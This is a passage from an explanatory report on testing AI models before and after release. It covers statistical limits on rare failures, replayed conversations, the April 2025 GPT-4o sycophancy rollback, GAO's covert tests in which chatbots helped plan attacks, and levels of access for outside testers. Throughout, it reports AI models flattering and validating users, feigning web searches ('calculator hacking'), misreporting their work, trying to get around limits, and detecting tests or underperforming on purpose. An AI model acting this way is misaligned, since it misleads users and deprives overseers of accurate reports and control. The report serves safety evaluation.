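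None of these companies, then, claimed that only users can test a model. That claim is still worth examining, because people can easily go from saying that tests miss some failures to saying that tests are not worth waiting for.

### Why wide use finds what tests miss

The simplest reason is that public use produces far more replies than testing does. If a model fails in one reply out of a million, a test of 10,000 replies has about a 1 percent chance of catching the failure. At a billion replies a day, the same failure happens about a thousand times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

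Testers also tend to look for harms they have already thought of. Few people would have thought to test for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a habit GPT-5.1 developed of using its web browser as a calculator but behaving as if it had done a search.

Other effects take time to appear. A tester with a week can't find out what months of conversation with a flattering chatbot do to a person, which was a concern with GPT-4o in 2025. Attackers also need time, which they can use after a release to study the safeguards, share what works and change their approach whenever the developer blocks something.

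Finally, people connect a model to new tools after the developer has tested it. If a customer can switch each of 30 tools on or off, there are more than a billion combinations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing a whole system instead of just a model adds sources of variation to the result, and testing several interacting agents adds more.

These points are hard to dispute, and they establish the weak form. How far they support the strong form depends on the kind of failure. A large enough test would find rare failures, which are missed mainly because there are too few trials, but no number of trials will reveal the effects of a tool that does not exist yet.

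### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how large a test would have to be. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run allows the tester to rule out high rates. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. Solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

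*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is well established in medicine, where a trial of a new drug may show no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers not to conclude from this that the drug is harmless, and recommends reporting 3/*n* as the highest plausible risk. The same can be done for AI models:

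| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 140,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test of that size cannot show this. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100 million conversations, a developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

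Public test sets can detect common failures but are too small to detect rare ones reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would still have a 73 percent chance of a perfect result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. If a model fails on one prompt in a hundred, 299 prompts give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

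The calculation also makes assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as that the trials are independent. A hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published zero and near-zero results. For one such result, OpenAI ran a single task many times. For others, Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A published rate of "0%" may not mean zero failures if the developer does not say how many trials there were or how it rounded.

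The trials must also resemble future use. Testers often choose difficult prompts, which can make the failure rate look too high, or leave out a whole type of use, which can make it look too low. If a model detects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in real use at all. There is no fixed failure rate to estimate against attackers, because they keep searching for the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

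The grader, whether a person or another AI model, can miss failures even in a representative test. If the grader notices only half of them, the real bound is twice the calculated one.

Wide use supplies enough trials quickly. At a billion replies a day, 300 million trials with real users would take just over seven hours. This is the best statistical argument for treating release as a test. But a reply counts as a clean trial only if someone has checked it. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, it would raise 3,000 false alarms in 300 million replies, and staff would have to find the one or two real failures among them.

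### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

If developers could predict rare failures from a smaller test, they would depend less on the public to find them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to do this at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Models choose their words partly at random, so a question that a model nearly always refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of this the question's elicitation probability.

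Later work shows that asking a model each question only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the question is repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

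Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every question in a test set and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They then look only at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores follow a regular pattern. If *S* is the share of questions that score above some level *ψ*, then for high scores

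ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

This is a straight line, and *a* is negative because fewer questions reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten scores and extend it. To forecast the risk of the riskiest question among *n*, they find the score at which *S* equals 1/*n* and convert it back into a probability. For example, with a test set of 1,000 questions, they can see how risk grows from the top 1 percent of questions to the top 0.1 percent, and use that to predict the risk of the riskiest question in 100,000.

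The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the risk from the riskiest question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates give the developer false confidence.

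The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from a large number of questions. This can be high even if each question is unlikely to get a harmful answer, because small chances add up over many questions.

An error of up to a factor of ten is tolerable if a developer only wants to know whether a problem is likely to appear after release. However, the experiments were much simpler than real use. Most of them measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The test questions and the questions to be forecast came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts also never covered more than a thousand times as many questions as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but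 nobody has confirmed this, and a line through ten points is a weak basis for forecasting what happens over a million times as many queries as were tested.

Later methods measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

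In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals, by breaking each event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million could be the result of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The queries are artificial strings of text generated by a fixed procedure. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as the failure rate in actual use.

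### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a more direct way to make tests resemble ordinary use, by reusing conversations people had with an earlier model. OpenAI removes information that identifies the user, cuts the conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, it can repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate the prediction was.

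*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, covering about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 series. Half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. When a rate changed substantially from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material, because the usual prompts do not test for other misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

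The method has made some bad predictions. It estimated that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to reduce. For GPT-5.4, the method was also no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, because many of the rates had barely changed.

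Even so, the results count against the strong form of the argument. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour known to OpenAI in ChatGPT conversations over this period. Williams and colleagues say the replay method would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out. Ordinary users were still necessary because they supplied the conversations, but those conversations were with an older model that was already public.

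Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the same method. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 published with its users' consent. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

Developers can also test a model in realistic use without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group inside the company used a model built for very long tasks, under monitoring. Their use exposed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the safeguards and then restored limited internal access.

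Replaying old conversations cannot entirely replace public use. It misses anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and it tests one reply at a time, so it does not show how users and the model adapt to each other. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will think of only after seeing what a new model can do.

### When release is a bad test

Developers should therefore test after release as well as before it. Testing after release cannot replace earlier testing, because a failure that users discover has already affected someone.

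Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss it. In 100 million real conversations it would happen about ten times, so wide use would almost certainly reveal it. This is an acceptable way to discover that a model makes ridiculous declarations of love, but not that it gives usable help with a biological weapon, because even one occurrence is too many and nothing the developer learns from it can reverse the harm.

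OpenAI accepts this limit in principle. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it anticipates models whose benefits would not justify their risks. The company says it would probably test these models in secure settings. It might also restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools they had helped develop.

Developers cannot correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run their own copy and train it further to remove refusals, and the developer cannot recall that copy or force its owner to install a safer version. The Bletchley roundtable made the same point about withdrawing open models, although it also recognised that they help with transparency and research. Angell and colleagues' research, for example, depended on access to the internals of models that anyone can download. This benefit is a good reason to publish the weights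 of models that have already passed demanding tests, including tests of what they can do after hostile retraining, but it does not justify publishing models' weights as a way of testing them.

A developer also learns little from a release if nobody monitors how people use the model. OpenAI gave this as one reason for offering its most capable models through its own services, where it can see misuse and respond. If it published the weights, it would have to rely on what people chose to report.

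Reports can reveal a problem, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Users of AI models likewise report only some failures, and they may never notice a false answer or a security flaw in a program.

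More monitoring reduces users' privacy. For its study of ChatGPT, OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business customers and temporary chats. Such limits are right, but they leave part of the supposed test unobserved.

Users who consent to the use of their data have also not necessarily consented to being test subjects. Participants in a drug trial hear about the risks before they agree to take part, whereas someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has not agreed to help find out whether it is safe. Developers can partly solve this for users by offering a voluntary preview with a clear warning about what remains untested. This does not help people who never use the model, such as the owner of a computer system that someone attacks with it.

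### The cost of waiting

Withholding a model also has drawbacks. People go without its help, and the developer learns later about problems that only use would reveal. OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people can discuss it more effectively once they have used it. If a developer keeps several generations of models to itself and then releases a much stronger one, people have to adjust to a larger change at once.

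OpenAI uses GPT-2 as its example of excessive caution. It says it initially withheld the model because it then expected AI to advance in a sudden leap, and treated existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, accused it of rewriting the history of AI safety. GPT-2 is indeed a poor example of a conflict between caution and learning from use, because OpenAI released it in stages and could learn from each version before deciding on the next.

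The drawbacks of waiting are a strong reason not to delay a model if its likely failures are minor and easy to correct. A day of monitored use may reveal more about such a model than an extra month of laboratory testing. The case against delay is much weaker when a failure could be severe, because a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot undo the harm.

Learning from ordinary users also depends on the next model resembling the current one. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones. For example, the company could learn only a limited amount from public use of GPT-5.6 Sol about how to guard GPT-6 Astra, which was far better at attacking browsers.

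## What has public use revealed, and how can exposure be limited?

Public use has exposed serious faults in models that had passed their developers' tests. The best documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In 2026, four popular chatbots helped US government investigators with ordinary customer accounts plan attacks.

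### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that by the weekend, users were complaining that ChatGPT praised them too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This is dangerous when people ask a chatbot for advice about their lives.

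The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

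OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally gave good results.
- Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it.
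- Experienced staff tried the model by hand. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

A few testers were uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released the update and later said that this was the wrong decision.

A *New York Times* investigation was more critical of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the investigation reported that an internal team had warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the warning because they prioritized ChatGPT usage. If this is right, OpenAI's testers had found the fault, and better tests alone would not have stopped the release.

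OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

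OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It can now block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. The company also planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early and comment on them, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not report honestly on its work, which is the kind of decision these rules call for.

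### Was the fault undetectable or only untested?

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that OpenAI did not know the model was disobeying the company's goals because it had not run the right tests. The evidence supports him. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Users also noticed the fault within days, so it was probably common enough for a test of a few hundred replies to catch, if the grader knew what to look for.

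Ordinary users tried the model in the A/B test, but the result was misleading because OpenAI mainly measured whether they liked it. This also weakens the claim that only ordinary users can properly test a model.

Adler also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A score would have helped only if the company had also decided how much agreement was too much, and the earlier version might have failed too. By March 2025, a month before the update, Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The *New York Times* investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

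Restoring the previous version therefore did not end concerns about ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. These links do not show that the chatbot caused the deaths. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so some people in crisis will use it regardless of its effect on them. One man told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

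This slower kind of harm is much harder to detect before release than flattery. Developers can approximate it by simulating long conversations. When OpenAI simulated long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Outside researchers have also found improvements. The AI laboratory Transluce, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But simulations don't measure how a model's responses affect the people who read them.

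### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examined whether a customer with bad intentions could get help from public chatbots. In spring 2026, its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. MeriTalk reported that the investigators chose these four because they are widely used, then randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results on 18 November.

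Safeguards across the four platforms refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They assembled it into plans and consulted experts, and GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform gave which answers.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one of the companies reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. The company found that about a third had drawn harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they were after, which would be enough for an attacker.

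GAO tested each platform only once. An attack that succeeds on its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. The results therefore prove that each set of safeguards could fail, but they don't show how often or which platform is safest. Anthropic made this objection, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms, and that the tests captured only one point in time.

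Anthropic also complained that GAO had not set a baseline. Without knowing how far the investigators would have got using only other sources, nobody can say how much the chatbots added. The objection is serious because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO referred to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. That is enough to show that the safeguards failed, but not how much more dangerous a chatbot makes a determined attacker.

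All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies and reported that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had produced them. Refusing known prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to untried ones. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts differently and considers paid US accounts like GAO's less risky than free or foreign ones. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

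A larger investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had similar results. Testers posed as teenagers planning violence in hundreds of tests. Eight of the ten chatbots gave them practical help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

Both investigations relied on small groups of people, not millions of users, testing the finished products with all their safeguards in place. A developer could commission the same kind of test before release, though the testers would lose some of the advantage of surprise.

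### Staged release and vetted access

Developers have several ways to learn from real use while exposing fewer people to a model's faults. One is to widen access in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated systems, practical use by employees, and release outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

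Internal use can reveal faults that appear only during long tasks. It did so with a long-running OpenAI model, and the company temporarily paused employees' access to it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* explains that tests built for short chatbot replies may be unreliable for such a model, because its behaviour becomes clear only as it works through a task. OpenAI retrained the model to remember users' instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and stops a session if the model tries to get around its limits. Employees are useful early testers because they can report problems directly to the people who built the model. However, they do not use it as the public would, and limiting the number of users does not protect outsiders if the model can act on the internet.

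OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to outside users in steps. IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow* reports that about 20 organisations had access at first. A group of this size can find faults that interfere with everyday professional work, but it will probably miss rare failures and cannot show how a model treats a lonely teenager. Lauren McHugh Olende of IBM objected that the group was largely undisclosed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the stage tested. Her colleague Chris Hay preferred to put everything "out in the wild" so that everybody could discover the problems. This approach would find more problems, but it would also expose everybody to the severe ones.

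Releasing a model in stages is useful only if the developer pauses between them to examine what happened. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small group, but then completed the full rollout in two days and spent the next two days monitoring the response. If it had paused the rollout at a small fraction of users over that weekend, it might have received the same complaints from far fewer people.

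Vetted access limits a dangerous ability to specialists whom the developer has checked, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. These specialists can find out how useful the ability is for defence and where the safeguards block legitimate work. They are unlikely to notice problems outside their field, and the developer still has to watch for misuse by approved users or anyone who takes over their accounts.

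Specialists can also vouch only for the versions they have tested. Before GPT-4o's first release in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to successive versions over several months. They spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This testing could not reveal a fault that OpenAI introduced with an update in April 2025. OpenAI reserved outside red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

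### Small trials and replayed conversations

In a trial on a small share of traffic, such as the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, the developer assigns users to the old or new version at random, so it can attribute even a small difference between the groups to the model. But the trial will detect only differences in what the developer has chosen to measure. For GPT-4o, OpenAI relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which a flattering model can improve.

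The developer could instead decide in advance which harms to look for and have graders check a sample of the conversations. Even a release to one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, though, would expose about 9 million people. An alpha phase with volunteers exposes fewer people and gives the developer their comments as well as their clicks, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably not typical users.

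Replaying old conversations through a new model exposes no users to its misbehavior, because they never see the new answers. This method can predict how often a model will misbehave, though some predictions have been badly wrong. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's public release through GPT-5.4 itself. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rate of misbehavior as public use. The differences showed that most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment rather than the use of older conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

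The environment is hardest to simulate when a model uses tools. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or change files. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' results.

The researchers tested this on roughly 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, and the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.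 The judge model may have missed unrealistic details, but the rates of misbehaviour in the simulated sessions were also similar to those in the real ones.

Even a perfect replay would become outdated, because people start using new tools and their requests change with the news and the seasons. In the GPT-5 series, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in public use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. A developer cannot assume that a rate measured at release will still be accurate a few months later.

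### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

After release, a developer can run the same graders on real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with identifying information automatically removed, and published only overall rates. This kind of monitoring measures how common a known fault is and whether it is becoming more common, with relatively little intrusion on users' privacy. It depends on accurate graders, and graders for deception often need the model's written reasoning to determine its intentions.

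To stop a particular attacker, a developer has to connect suspicious requests to an account, which is more intrusive than measuring overall rates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company identified and disrupted over six months. Those using Claude included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic could study how real attackers used the model, which is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. But it could do this only after the attackers had started, and readers cannot tell from the operations it found how many it missed.

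The GAO tests show that monitoring can come too late. In the electrical grid scenario, both platforms removed some information after giving it to the investigators. Such monitoring can keep an attacker from getting more help, but the attacker may have saved the earlier answers. To limit the intrusion on everyone else, platforms can use anonymous statistics for routine measurement and investigate individual accounts only when there are signs of serious harm.

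Incident reports can reveal harm that happens outside the conversation, where the developer's graders can't see it. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These cases can show that a type of harm exists and which models deserve investigation. Like other voluntary reports, they can't show how common the harm is, and they seldom establish its cause. A report can also be hard to recognise as a sign of harm because it may sound like praise, as the emails Altman received in March 2025 did.

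When something goes wrong inside a company, outsiders depend largely on what the company discloses or a legal investigation uncovers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is an allegation. Even if every company published a count of its incidents, counts made by different rules would be hard to compare.

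Withdrawing a model stops further exposure once a developer has found a fault. OpenAI could reverse the April update within about a day because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own computers. Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether took much longer. In August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company soon restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model on 13 February 2026. OpenAI gave declining use as the reason, but The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people rely on it, which is a good reason to look for such faults early.

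### The comparison with drug trials

Drug regulation has a more established system for testing before and after release. A new drug typically goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to as many as several thousand. Regulators review the results before they approve it. Once the drug is on the market, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and researchers can study medical records. This surveillance is necessary because the trials are too small to find rare reactions, but regulators still require the trials.

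Like a drug trial, an A/B test assigns people to groups at random. But a drug trial follows patients' health and usually specifies the main outcome in advance, whereas OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update measured approval and use. A drug company that asked patients only whether they liked a pill could easily miss that it was harming them. Drug trials also compare patients who take the drug with others who don't, the kind of baseline that Anthropic found missing from GAO's tests.

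The comparison with drugs is less helpful in other respects. Drugs need a regulator's approval before they go on sale. In May 2026, the White House was still considering an order that would require approval for AI models, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. A drug also keeps the same composition after its trials, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It would be impractical to run a trial lasting several years for each update. But a developer can replay a million conversations through every new version, and drug makers have no equivalent.

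Surveillance is easier for AI developers in some ways, because they can examine a model's conversations directly and withdraw a faulty version within a day. But they usually don't know what happens to a user after a conversation, while a doctor may see the same patient again and notice that something is wrong.

The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. Attackers look for ways around a model's safeguards, so testing cannot estimate how often misuse will occur as reliably as a drug trial can estimate how often a side effect will occur. A drug's side effects also fall on the patients who take it, whereas the victims of an attack like those in GAO's scenarios might never have used a chatbot.

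## How much time and access do outside testers get?

GAO's investigators didn't need permission because they tested public chatbots with ordinary customer accounts. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. The developer decides what testers may see and for how long, which limits what they can conclude.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Outside evaluators often get only this, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Black-box access is enough to find a dangerous ability or a working jailbreak, but not to rule one out, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

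Black-box testers learn more if the developer gives them a version of the model without safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or the ordinary model with its filters switched off. Testers can then estimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that holds sensitive research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that both models completed the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did a kind of original security research it had not seen before.

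Some developers let testers read the model's raw chain of thought, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model fails a dangerous task, its written reasoning may show whether it lacked the ability or chose not to use it. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour, so reasoning with no sign of bad intentions is only moderate evidence of good ones.

Grey-box access lets testers see or change part of the model's internal workings. For example, testers may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a forbidden answer begins with three particular tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 100 after the tokens before it. The chance of getting all three is 1 in a million. A tester who can only read answers would need about a million attempts to see this once, whereas a tester with log-probabilities can calculate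 the probability directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the tester chooses. This can bring out abilities that the model does not usually show, and so gives a better estimate of what it can do at its best.

White-box access lets testers see everything, including the model's internal activity as it runs. They can check that activity for signs of lying or deliberate underperformance instead of relying on what the model writes. Researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour that prompts alone had missed, but those were models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model.

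Documents also help testers. A description of the training data shows which dangerous subjects the model may have learned about. The system prompt can reveal that a model did not answer a question because its instructions forbade it. Full reports of the developer's own tests let outsiders look for mistakes in the methods and check the published claims. Developers can also offer much less. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is quick to provide, but the tester has to take the developer's word for it.

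Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, early saved versions, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning | System prompt, dangerous subjects in the training data, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious faults |
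| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the responses of safety filters | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | More reliably, what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internals and its filters | Also the detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Most accurately, how dangerous the model is and whether the developer's reported results are right |

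They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. The proposal is sensible, but someone has to judge in advance how large a change is. For example, OpenAI expected the April 2025 GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

One kind of access cannot fully replace another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find with prompts even if the tester has every document. A tester with only a few days will not have time to read a large number of documents and will get more use from log-probabilities, which reduce the number of samples needed.

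### The record since GPT-4

No official record shows how long outside testers have had with each model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also omits every model with no published duration. The table shows most of the list's entries and adds METR's figure for Claude Opus 5.5.

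| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
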